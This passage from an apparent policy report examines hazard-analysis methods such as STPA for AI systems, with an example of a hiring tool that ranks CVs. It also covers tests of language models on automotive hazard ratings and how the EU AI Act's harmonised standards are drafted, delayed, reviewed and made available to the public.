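The managers' cut-off can become unsafe even if the tool ranks every applicant correctly. In a normal year, 200 of the 2,000 applicants deserve a place on the shortlist, and the recruiters open 200 CVs. If 4,000 people apply, about 400 will deserve a place, so about 200 good applicants will fall below the cut-off. None of the four lists above would lead readers directly to this hazard, because nothing is wrong with the data or the model.

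**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts look for reasons why a controller might act unsafely. A recruiter may skip the check because her manager judges her by speed, or because nobody has told her that the tool is unreliable for unusual careers. Rismani and colleagues found one kind of scenario that conventional STPA does not usually cover, in which an AI system changes and the safeguards don't keep up. Suppose an update fixes the career-gap problem. The random check finds nothing for months, so the managers drop it. When the next update introduces a new fault, nobody notices.

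The scenarios lead to safety requirements. For example, the tool could hold rejection letters until a recruiter has read the sample without seeing the scores. The group could set its cut-off as a share of applicants, and the software company could tell customers to repeat the full check after every update.

An AI tool can also move up the control structure without any technical change. Rismani and colleagues studied a system that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. The system changes from an adviser that doctors may ignore to a controller if the hospital requires them to act on its alarms. Similarly, if the supermarket group told its recruiters to justify any departure from the ranking, the tool would in effect make the decisions.

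The paper's other two cases were an insulin pump that learns its doses and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In all three, the lead author did the analysis and checked the results against the literature and with experts. STPA worked for quite different kinds of AI and for losses other than injury, but nobody analysed the same systems with FMEA or a list, so the cases don't show that it finds more than other methods. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* reports that people often regard STPA as covering everything the older methods find and more, but for AI this is still mostly an expectation.

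STPA also takes a lot of time. For the insulin pump, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone who already works in system safety needs a few weeks to learn the method, and recommends that AI companies without a structured method start with a narrow trial. It also recommends that they publish which method they use, since outsiders can't otherwise judge a company's claim to have found the important hazards.

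### Experiments with practitioners and language models

A method is of little use if the people who should apply it don't care. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had templates for responsible AI (RAI). One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after the work was done, only to show clients that it had complied.

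The researchers then tried to interest such people with stories about unexpected harm from their own products. In one example, an AI system for planning lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The researchers used a language model to write these stories, which were meant to be concrete, severe and surprising. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, some saw stories of this kind and others saw plainer ones generated from a simple prompt.

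Participants who saw the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms. They added five times as many new categories and 3.5 times as many subcategories. Since the time rose more than the number of categories, the stories probably worked by making people search for longer, and they did not make the search more efficient. The sample was small, and the new categories were not necessarily important. Even so, the result suggests that a team's motivation can matter as much as the form it fills in.

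Language models could also do part of the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) explains that developers of machine learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA, partly because both are laborious and depend on experienced safety engineers. It proposes that a language model do much of an STPA, with people checking the critical steps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this and reports high accuracy on STPA tasks taken from existing analyses of real systems.

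A larger test, reported in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave less encouraging results. The researchers collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced for carmakers under ISO 26262. Each describes a situation in which a car suddenly accelerates or pulls without the driver intending it. Nine language models described what could happen and who was at risk, then rated severity, exposure and controllability. Another language model graded the descriptions against the engineers' versions, after the researchers had checked that its grades closely matched those of human experts.

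| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the people at risk | Most scores above 0.9 out of 1 |
| Describe the chain of events | Best score 0.20 out of 1 |
| Assign the safety level | Best macro-F1 score 0.261 |

The macro-F1 score accounts for missed cases and false alarms at each safety level, then averages the results across levels, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common level. A perfect score is 1. Simple hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models often left out details that affect the level of danger. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's description included only a straight urban road.

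Among cases that needed a safety level, the models wrongly classified 14.9% as needing only ordinary quality management, and this rose to 41.0% when they were asked to write out their reasoning. This error is more dangerous than the reverse because engineers would then leave out safety requirements that the car needs.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found a similar tendency in cybersecurity. On 18 questions, five models' risk ratings followed roughly the same pattern as those of senior and specialist experts but were consistently lower. A company that let such a model delete the hazards it rated as minor from a long list could lose some that experts would have kept.

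Neither experiment tests whether models can find hazards. Wu and colleagues told the models in advance which fault had occurred, and the cybersecurity questions came with prepared scenarios. The SAFARI results are for models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and later models may do better. For now, the evidence supports using a language model to suggest hazards and leaving the ratings to people, because people can quickly check and reject a bad suggestion but may never review a hazard that was rated too low.

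### When a list narrows the search

Lists are most useful for problems that many AI systems share and that are already well described. A small company may never have heard of data poisoning, or may not realise that testing a model on its own training data makes it look better than it is. Its engineers would learn about both in an hour by reading the 24 entries in the 2023 list by Schnitzer and colleagues. Lists also let researchers compare documents on a large scale. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers used the repository's categories and others to examine more than 1,000 laws and policies on AI.

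A team that treats a list as the whole search risks missing hazards, because every list reflects where its compilers looked. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy of AI harms from comments on Reddit, a discussion site whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The paper warns that the taxonomy probably under-represents harms to older people and women, the applicants most at risk from the hiring tool. Lists based on audit experience can have gaps too. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give fairness, privacy, governance and transparency as the four categories that a CV-screening tool calls for. An auditor who checked only those four would not look for hidden text that raises an applicant's score, because that belongs under security.

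General wording can also end a search too early. "Insufficiently representative data" correctly describes the hiring tool's hazard, but an engineer could find equal proportions of men and women in the data and tick the entry off.

For these reasons, the software company should probably write its own scenarios first, with recruiters and some people who have returned to work after a long break, and only then check a list for hazards the team missed. A HAZOP session would be a reasonable start for a small team, and a full STPA makes more sense once the tool affects many thousands of applicants. No published experiment seems to have tested this order against the reverse, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give several teams the same hiring tool with known faults, show half of them a list at the start and the other half at the end, and count the faults that each group finds.

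## How the European standards are written and adopted

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the AI Act, whereas the hazard lists and methods in the previous section have no legal force. The people who write such a standard therefore decide much of what the Act means in practice. They work in a committee run by two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and the committee's minutes and membership list are not public.

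### From an international text to a European one

An ISO/IEC standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national standards body. If enough members of the responsible committee vote for it and promise to send experts, a working group writes a draft and revises it until the committee broadly agrees. National bodies then vote on a full draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. National bodies may vote again on a final version before ISO and IEC publish the standard. The whole process typically takes three years.

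CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard without rewriting it, as they did with ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024. This saves them from negotiating the content again. It also carries over everything in the international text, including the organisational definition of risk. That definition didn't matter much for voluntary guidance, but it became a problem when the Commission needed standards to support a law.

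### The request of May 2023

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. On 22 May 2023, the Commission formally asked them for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The AI Act became law more than a year later, so the committee started work while legislators were still changing the text. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 with one that matched the final Act.

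Using the ISO/IEC standards would have been quicker than writing new ones. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious candidate. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it ruled the standard out because of "foundational differences" between the two management systems in their concept of risk and overall objective. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes what the new standards should look like.

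ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own view of risk and set its own limits. For the hiring tool, a presumption of conformity based on that standard could therefore have protected a company whose managers cared mainly about being sued.

### Missed deadlines

The 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work was behind schedule and would probably continue into 2026. The standards bodies also missed a later target of August 2025.

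The Commission already knew that the drafts had problems, because about a dozen officials had reviewed all of them in February 2025. It said the main issues were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The level of detail matters because, if a draft asked only for "suitable" training data, the software company couldn't tell whether a dataset with very few career gaps was good enough.

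The committee also had trouble agreeing on how to work. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith attributes these debates to a tension between finishing in time and getting the technical content right.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took steps to speed up their standards work. They allowed drafts that pass the enquiry to skip the final vote, and they planned to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups. A small group can settle a text much faster than a large one, but a trade union or consumer group with one overworked expert is less likely to have a seat in it. If the final vote is also skipped, there are fewer chances to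 object later.

### How the delay changed the law

The rules for high-risk systems such as the hiring tool were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025, it was clear that providers would not have the standards in time. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day the AI part of the package took effect, six days before the original deadline.

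| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which give the reasons for the law, list the missing standards as one cause of the delay. They also list the late arrival of other guidance and of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. Even if JTC 21 had finished on time, some countries would have had no authority ready to check the hiring tool.

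The Commission originally wanted to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with the two dates in the table as the latest possible start. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law has fixed dates instead. These give companies a date to plan for. They also remove an incentive for committee members employed by providers to work slowly and so postpone their employers' obligations. The disadvantage is that the rules will apply on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are not ready. A provider without a harmonised standard can still comply, but it has to show this in its own way and gets no presumption of conformity.

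The amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type of high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. After a significant design change, the provider must comply fully.

The grace period could give the software company a reason to delay fixing its hiring tool. Suppose the company sells the tool in 2026 and discovers the career-gap problem in 2028. If retraining the model counts as a significant design change, fixing the problem would bring the whole tool under the Act's requirements, while leaving it alone would not. The company would have to obey equality law either way.

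Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can fill the gap by writing "common specifications" itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might also issue guidance, which would help providers understand the rules but wouldn't give them the same legal protection.

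### EN 18286, the first standard to finish

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard for the AI Act to complete the process. The dates below come from two iTeh Standards catalogue pages, *prEN 18286* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The enquiry result comes from CEN and CENELEC's announcement.

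| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The draft goes to public enquiry |
| January 2026 | It fails the enquiry vote and receives 1,288 comments |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes, and the draft passes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

The October 2025 shortcut applies only to drafts that pass their enquiry, and this one did not. The committee had to deal with the comments and put the text to a second vote.

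CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. A software company that makes a hiring tool can now use the standard to show that it meets Article 17 of the EU AI Act, for example by showing that someone is responsible for testing each update of the tool. The resulting presumption of conformity does not cover the training data or the number of applicants the tool wrongly rejects, because those fall under other articles and standards.

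#### What the Commission checks

Before the European Commission cites a standard, it checks whether the content accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. For AI standards, the Commission's own staff do this review instead of the outside consultants it often hires. The staff use a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission agreed for harmonised standards in general.

Some of its criteria suit AI standards badly. One is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Read literally, this would rule out any quality management standard, since those standards set requirements for the company. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, presumably because Article 17 itself requires a management system.

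The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, could have more difficulty meeting another criterion, which is that a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and its tests should be reproducible. The draft lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk. The Commission will have to decide whether a limit that a provider sets in advance and justifies in writing is still arbitrary.

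After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object formally if it believes that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

#### When the others might arrive

No other AI Act standard appears to have reached citation by early December 2026.

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. The enquiry on prEN 18228 began on 7 May 2026, so at roughly the same speed the Commission would cite it in late April 2027, about seven months before the rules apply to the hiring tool. The draft could move faster if it passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, but it could easily take longer because it deals with the more disputed question of how much interference with people's rights is acceptable.

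Seven months is a short time for a small provider to set its criteria, test its product, retrain a model and assemble the file. The software company would be unwise to wait for the final text, because most of the work that Article 9 requires would be useful under any version of the standard.

The amendment also requires the Commission to request further standards from CEN and CENELEC "without undue delay" for products that fall under both the AI Act and another safety law. These are meant to build on the cited AI Act standards, so delays to the current set would also delay the new ones.

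### Who writes them

Experts join JTC 21 mainly through national standards bodies. A person or company joins the national committee, which can nominate experts for the European working groups. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body ILNAS, offers "market players" a way to follow and contribute to both the European and the international work. When a draft is ready, the national bodies vote on it, not the individual experts.

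Other organisations can take part without a vote. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 with partner or liaison status, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Equinet is probably the closest thing to a representative for applicants rejected by a hiring tool. EU law also gives a special role to four organisations that represent groups with little money for standards work. The funding figures below are yearly averages for all their standardisation work, including AI.

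| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

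Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the Act to the experts and warn them about drafts that would fail the later review, but they do not vote or write the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which complained to the Ombudsman, says a few large companies dominate the work. In response, the European Commission cites a questionnaire that the inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. In its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

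This figure combines four very different groups, so civil society's own share could be small. Someone counted as "independent" might be a consultant to AI companies, which is why the Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. The full results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's summary gives no response rate.

A headcount also says little about who does the work. Suppose a committee has 100 experts, 52 of them from outside industry. If those 52 can each spare two days a month while the 48 from industry can spare five, the totals are

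52 × 2 = 104 days and 48 × 5 = 240 days.

Industry would then supply a minority of the experts but 70% of the working time. These numbers are invented, but the Commission reports that the four organisations in the table have difficulty with long projects and the cost of taking part.

The Commission also argues that companies should have a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for including them. Someone who has built a CV-ranking model will know which tests are feasible, and a standard must be feasible to apply if it is to protect anyone. But strict requirements cost providers money, and the harm from weak ones falls on job applicants, so it is reasonable to ask who employs the people writing the standards.

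### The standards bodies' defence

CEN and CENELEC can point to several safeguards. Anyone interested can try to join through a national body. The committees work by consensus, which means that no important group still firmly opposes the text on a substantial issue. Consensus does not require unanimity, but it gives a determined minority more influence than a simple majority vote would. In an annex to the Commission's reply, the two organisations say that every draft goes to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment through the national bodies. They also say they have done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that ETUC coordinates.

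The enquiry is the most convincing of these safeguards. EN 18286 failed its first vote, which shows that national bodies do not approve every draft, and the committee had to revise the text before it could pass. However, the October 2025 measures weaken this safeguard, because valid comments on a draft that passes may not be addressed until the next edition.

The other safeguards depend on people having time and knowing that the work exists. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC wrote their answer. It tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details (ETUC, 2025). A charity for carers returning to work could comment during an enquiry, but by then the experts would have spent years settling the structure of the standard, and the charity couldn't find out which arguments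 they had already rejected.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the Commission, in May 2025, for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafts the risk management standard, and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied in August that the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

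By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission 13 questions about its monitoring of the work, the secrecy rules and the balance of interests.

The Commission's reply of 12 February 2026 makes its earlier answer about the minutes look rather weak, because it confirms that the documents are on an internal platform of the standards organisations and that several Commission officials can log in to the committee's folders. The Commission's position on affiliations is stronger, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants also should not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

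#### When does a standard become law?

The legal dispute depends on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must monitor in detail how harmonised standards are made. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that these standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the requested standards.

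The Observatory argues that the process should therefore be open as well. The Commission disagrees, because a standard has legal effect only once the Official Journal cites it. It argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law until then, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

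The Commission's reading fits the wording of the 2024 judgment, which concerned finished standards. It is less satisfactory in practice, because people affected by a hiring tool get the strongest right to see a standard only after drafting has ended.

The Observatory also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts, but not to disclosing them, since CEN and CENELEC could keep an engineer from a large AI company on the committee and publish her employer's name. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. That concern makes sense for drafts, which people might otherwise buy, but much less for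 a list of employers.

#### The decision of November 2026

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the content of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more.

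The European Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her office publicised them two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission does not seem to have answered them publicly by early December.

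The European Commission's current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. When the Commission writes the new requests that the 2026 amendment calls for, it could ask them to publish these reports and to include the number of experts from each kind of employer and the response rate for any survey.

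## Whether auditors and regulators can use the standards

The AI Act requires either the provider or an outside "notified body" to check a high-risk system before sale, as Buscemi and colleagues explain. Providers of hiring tools do the check themselves, so the first outsiders to read the software company's records may be a purchasing manager at the supermarket group, an inspector from a national authority or a lawyer for a rejected applicant. Few of these people are engineers. They need access to the standard, terms they can understand, a criterion that a company can fail, and evidence they can inspect for themselves.

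### What it costs to read a standard

NIST's framework and the European code of practice are free to read, and CSET offers a free English translation of China's standard. Most of the other documents cost money. DIN sells the draft of prEN 18228 from €173.40. ISO charges CHF 159 for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. A shop on the Gulf standards organisation's website lists the same ISO document at $206.92.

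A certification company can easily afford this, but a charity that advises jobseekers may not be able to, and one document is rarely enough. ISO/IEC 42006 cites four other standards as binding references. Many of its clauses are a single sentence applying a clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. If the other four cost about the same, all five would cost nearly CHF 800.

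### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

In September 2018, two non-profit organisations that work to make the law freely available asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three covered toy safety, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered detecting nickel released from coated items. The Commission refused. EU rules on access to documents protect commercial interests, including copyright, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the Commission saw none. It argued that the European system could not work without paid access. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

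On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision in case C-588/21 P. The judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), first establishes that the four standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. A private body writes a harmonised standard, but the Commission requests it, sets requirements for its content, supervises the work, helps to pay for it and decides whether to cite it. Following the standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, and proving compliance in any other way may be difficult or even impossible.

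The Court then reasoned that the rule of law requires free access to EU law, partly so that the people it protects can check whether companies obey it. Anyone who wants to challenge a presumption of conformity has to show that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is not fit for its purpose. If a harmonised standard on risk management covered the hiring tool, the woman in place 640 could hardly show either without reading the standard. The Court concluded that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

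CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) emphasises that the ruling did not abolish copyright in standards. The judgment also came almost five and a half years after the first request, which is far too long for someone who wants to contest a decision on their job application.

#### What followed

National standards bodies set up online platforms to make access easier, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*. The Commission also began to release international standards on request, and ISO and IEC took it to court in December 2024 (MLex, *EU Commission taken to court over disclosure of international standards*, 2025). Among other grounds, they argue that the Commission failed to consult them and never assessed whether the public interest extends from harmonised standards to international ones (Official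 Journal of the EU, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). The dispute matters for AI because European standards bodies often adopt ISO/IEC texts unchanged.

The Court of Justice ruled again on access to standards on 21 April 2026, in case C-155/24. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted to check whether filter cigarettes met the EU's emission limits, which depend on measurement methods in ISO standards. According to IBF Solutions, the Court held that individuals must have effective access to those standards free of charge and that the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment. They believe the EU has no immediate duty to publish the standards in full, because people can get access through the existing rules on requesting documents.

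EN 18286, on quality management, has been cited in the Official Journal, so the reasoning of 2024 should apply to it. That reasoning does not yet apply to prEN 18228, which is still a draft. It is harder still to extend to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006, because following them gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The cigarette ruling is less helpful for AI because EU law requires laboratories to use the ISO methods for cigarettes, while harmonised standards under the AI Act are voluntary.

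A new law could make access simpler. By early October 2026, the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists access to harmonised standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems that prompted the revision. The proposal covers the digitalisation and accessibility of standards, but the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

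### Fifteen pages of definitions

A reader who buys the 71-page draft of prEN 18228 starts with definitions of at least 66 terms, which run from page 6 to page 21 and take up about a fifth of the document. The definitions are useful because an inspector and a company need to mean the same thing by "serious incident". The draft also takes many of its legal terms from the AI Act, so a lawyer will recognise them.

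*AI Risk Management* gives some ordinary words a special meaning. A newcomer may not notice this, so these words are more likely to mislead than technical terms such as "hazardous situation", which a newcomer will look up.

| Term | What a newcomer might assume | Meaning in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | The most advanced methods available | What people currently accept as good practice |
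| Verification | Somebody tested it | Somebody confirmed it with evidence, possibly by reviewing documents |
| Affected | Influenced in any way | Harmed or disadvantaged, directly or indirectly |
| User | The company that bought the system | Any person who interacts with it in use |
| Subject | Anyone the system assesses | Someone who takes part in a real-world test |

These differences could change the result of an inspection. Suppose the software company writes in its file that it "verified" the random check on low-scoring CVs. A lawyer might assume that somebody had watched recruiters do the check, when an employee had only read the customer's written procedure. She should ask what evidence the company had for the claim.

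Many definitions also depend on others. To understand the definition of "residual risk", a reader has to look up eight more, not counting the notes. It refers to "risk" and "risk control measure". The definition of "risk" refers to "harm" and "severity", "severity" refers to "hazard", and "harm" refers to "person", "interference" and "fundamental right".

The May 2026 text also has some wrong cross-references. The definition of "intended purpose" refers readers to entry 3.3.1 for the meaning of "AI system", but that entry defines "testing". Two references for real-world testing lead to the entry on test reports. Newcomers depend on these references, which an engineer who already knows the terms would probably never follow. The committee can easily correct these errors before publication, and it would find more if it asked a few non-engineers to read the draft.

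### Replacing "appropriate" with something checkable

Standards and laws often require "appropriate" measures or "suitable" data. These words let one document cover many kinds of system, but they are almost useless to an inspector without technical training, because the company can nearly always find an expert who considers its measures appropriate. The invented examples below show how the software company could make three general requirements specific enough to check.

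| General requirement | Version that an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| Test on a suitable number of older applicants | The test includes at least 2,700 applicants over 50 |
| Monitor the tool regularly | The company repeats the test within 30 days of every update and dates the result |
| Ensure appropriate human oversight | Before rejection letters go out, recruiters read 50 random CVs from below the cut-off without seeing the scores |

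An inspector could check everything in the right-hand column with a calendar and the company's records. But a criterion that is easy to check can still be far too weak, and an inspector would need to know about recruitment and equality law to recognise that. Inspectors don't have to make this judgement in China, where the pass marks are fixed, but they do under prEN 18228, which lets the provider set the limit.

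#### From the AI Act to 66 checks

In a paper published in December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues tried to turn all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into checks. They grouped the legal duties under 11 headings. Seven, including transparency and human oversight, come from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers divided the 11 headings into 48 narrower requirements and attached 66 checks, most of which come from existing standards, an auditing manual and research papers.

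The mapping labels each check as either a control of documents and procedures or a test of the system's behaviour, and shows whether it concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. Someone who knows only the law can therefore start from an article of the law and find what to ask for.

| Article | Narrower requirement | What to check | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fairness in data | Whether the company has examined its datasets for gaps in representation | Test |
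| 10 | Fairness in algorithms | Whether it applies fairness metrics across protected groups | Test |
| 14 | Human in the loop | Whether a person can take control at any time | Control |
| 12 and 17 | Incident reporting | Whether users can report problems or contest results | Control |

A lawyer could already put all four questions to the software company, but "yes" would be an acceptable answer to each, whatever the results were. The second check requires only that the company apply fairness metrics. In the earlier example, the tool shortlisted 60% of deserving applicants with career gaps and 90% of those without. If career gaps counted as a protected characteristic, a company that had measured this difference and done nothing about it would still pass the check.

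Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests, including just one of the nine checks under risk management. Two of those nine cover whether the system counts as high-risk, and none covers whether the residual risk is acceptable, which is the central requirement of Article 9. For risk management, the mapping relies heavily on ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000, which don't set an acceptable level of residual risk either. Buscemi and colleagues expect prEN 18228 to provide a firmer structure once it is finished.

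They applied the mapping to one system, which detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Some entries report what the engineers did, such as testing the system with artificial attacks. Others are instructions for the future, such as providing a datasheet that describes the data. The numbering also differs between the two parts of the paper. In the mapping, check M4.5 is about telling people that they are dealing with AI, but in the Scania case it is about datasheets. The case shows that the categories can organise an engineering team's evidence. It doesn't show whether an inspector could use them alone, or whether two inspectors would reach the same verdict.

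That last question needs an answer because the researchers worry most that different companies and countries will turn the same legal duty into very different checks. When AI engineers classified the Act's text for Schnitzer and colleagues, they disagreed on about one requirement in six, even though they had the same instructions and employer.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the competence of auditors

Another way to make standards usable is to make sure that the people who apply them know enough. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, does this for certifiers. ISO sets these minimum requirements for each auditor:

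| Subject | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Education | University level or equivalent |
| Work | Four years full time in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems |
| Training | 24 hours, including audits of AI management systems |
| Audit experience | Ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years |

An audit team leader must also gain audit experience under someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had done so when the standard came out, so audits against the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 count instead for up to two years after 2025.

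The standard divides the necessary knowledge among the audit team, so it matters less that a data protection lawyer could meet these requirements without ever having built a model. Every auditor must understand AI concepts, ISO/IEC 42001, the relevant law and the client's line of business. The team as a whole must also know about risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, software development and machine learning. It must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. At the software company, for example, the team might start from complaints by applicants with career gaps and discover that nobody repeats the fairness test after updates.

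ISO/IEC 42006 has the same weakness as the other standards. It lists the subjects that auditors must know, but the certification body decides how well they must know them. One certifier might require auditors who can spot that a company tested only six-month career gaps, while another might accept auditors who can explain what bias means. Accreditation bodies, which can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess certifiers, would have to notice the difference.

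#### Independence and secrecy

A certifier earns money from the companies it audits, so ISO also limits what else it may sell them. It may not advise a certification client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits under another name. It may teach public courses with general content. During an audit it may point out possible improvements, but it may not recommend a particular solution. It may not outsource the audit work. These rules prevent auditors from assessing their own work, though the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

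Before the audit, the client has to report any confidential information it wants to withhold, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without it. If not, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This rule is sensible, but a buyer who sees only the certificate may not learn what the auditors were unable to examine. The supermarket group should ask the software company whether it withheld anything about the 60,000 past applications.

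The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer can request the right document. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. This warning helps readers who might mistake a certified management system for a certified hiring tool.

ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to this kind of certification. It sets no requirements for inspectors at national authorities, or for a provider's own staff when they check a hiring tool under the AI Act.

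### Who can see the evidence

For someone without technical training, the best evidence is often a few concrete cases. A lawyer might not be able to judge a model's error analysis, but she could read 20 pairs of CVs that are identical except for a four-year career gap and compare the model's scores. Few of the documents require such direct evidence, and the people at risk never see most of the evidence that the documents do require.

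| Document | Evidence | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework | What the organisation chooses to record | Whoever the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Records of assessments, treatment and audits | The certifier |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management file | The provider, and authorities that request it |
| China's standard | Assessment report with evidence for each provision | The regulator |
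| European code of practice | Model Report with sample inputs and outputs | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |

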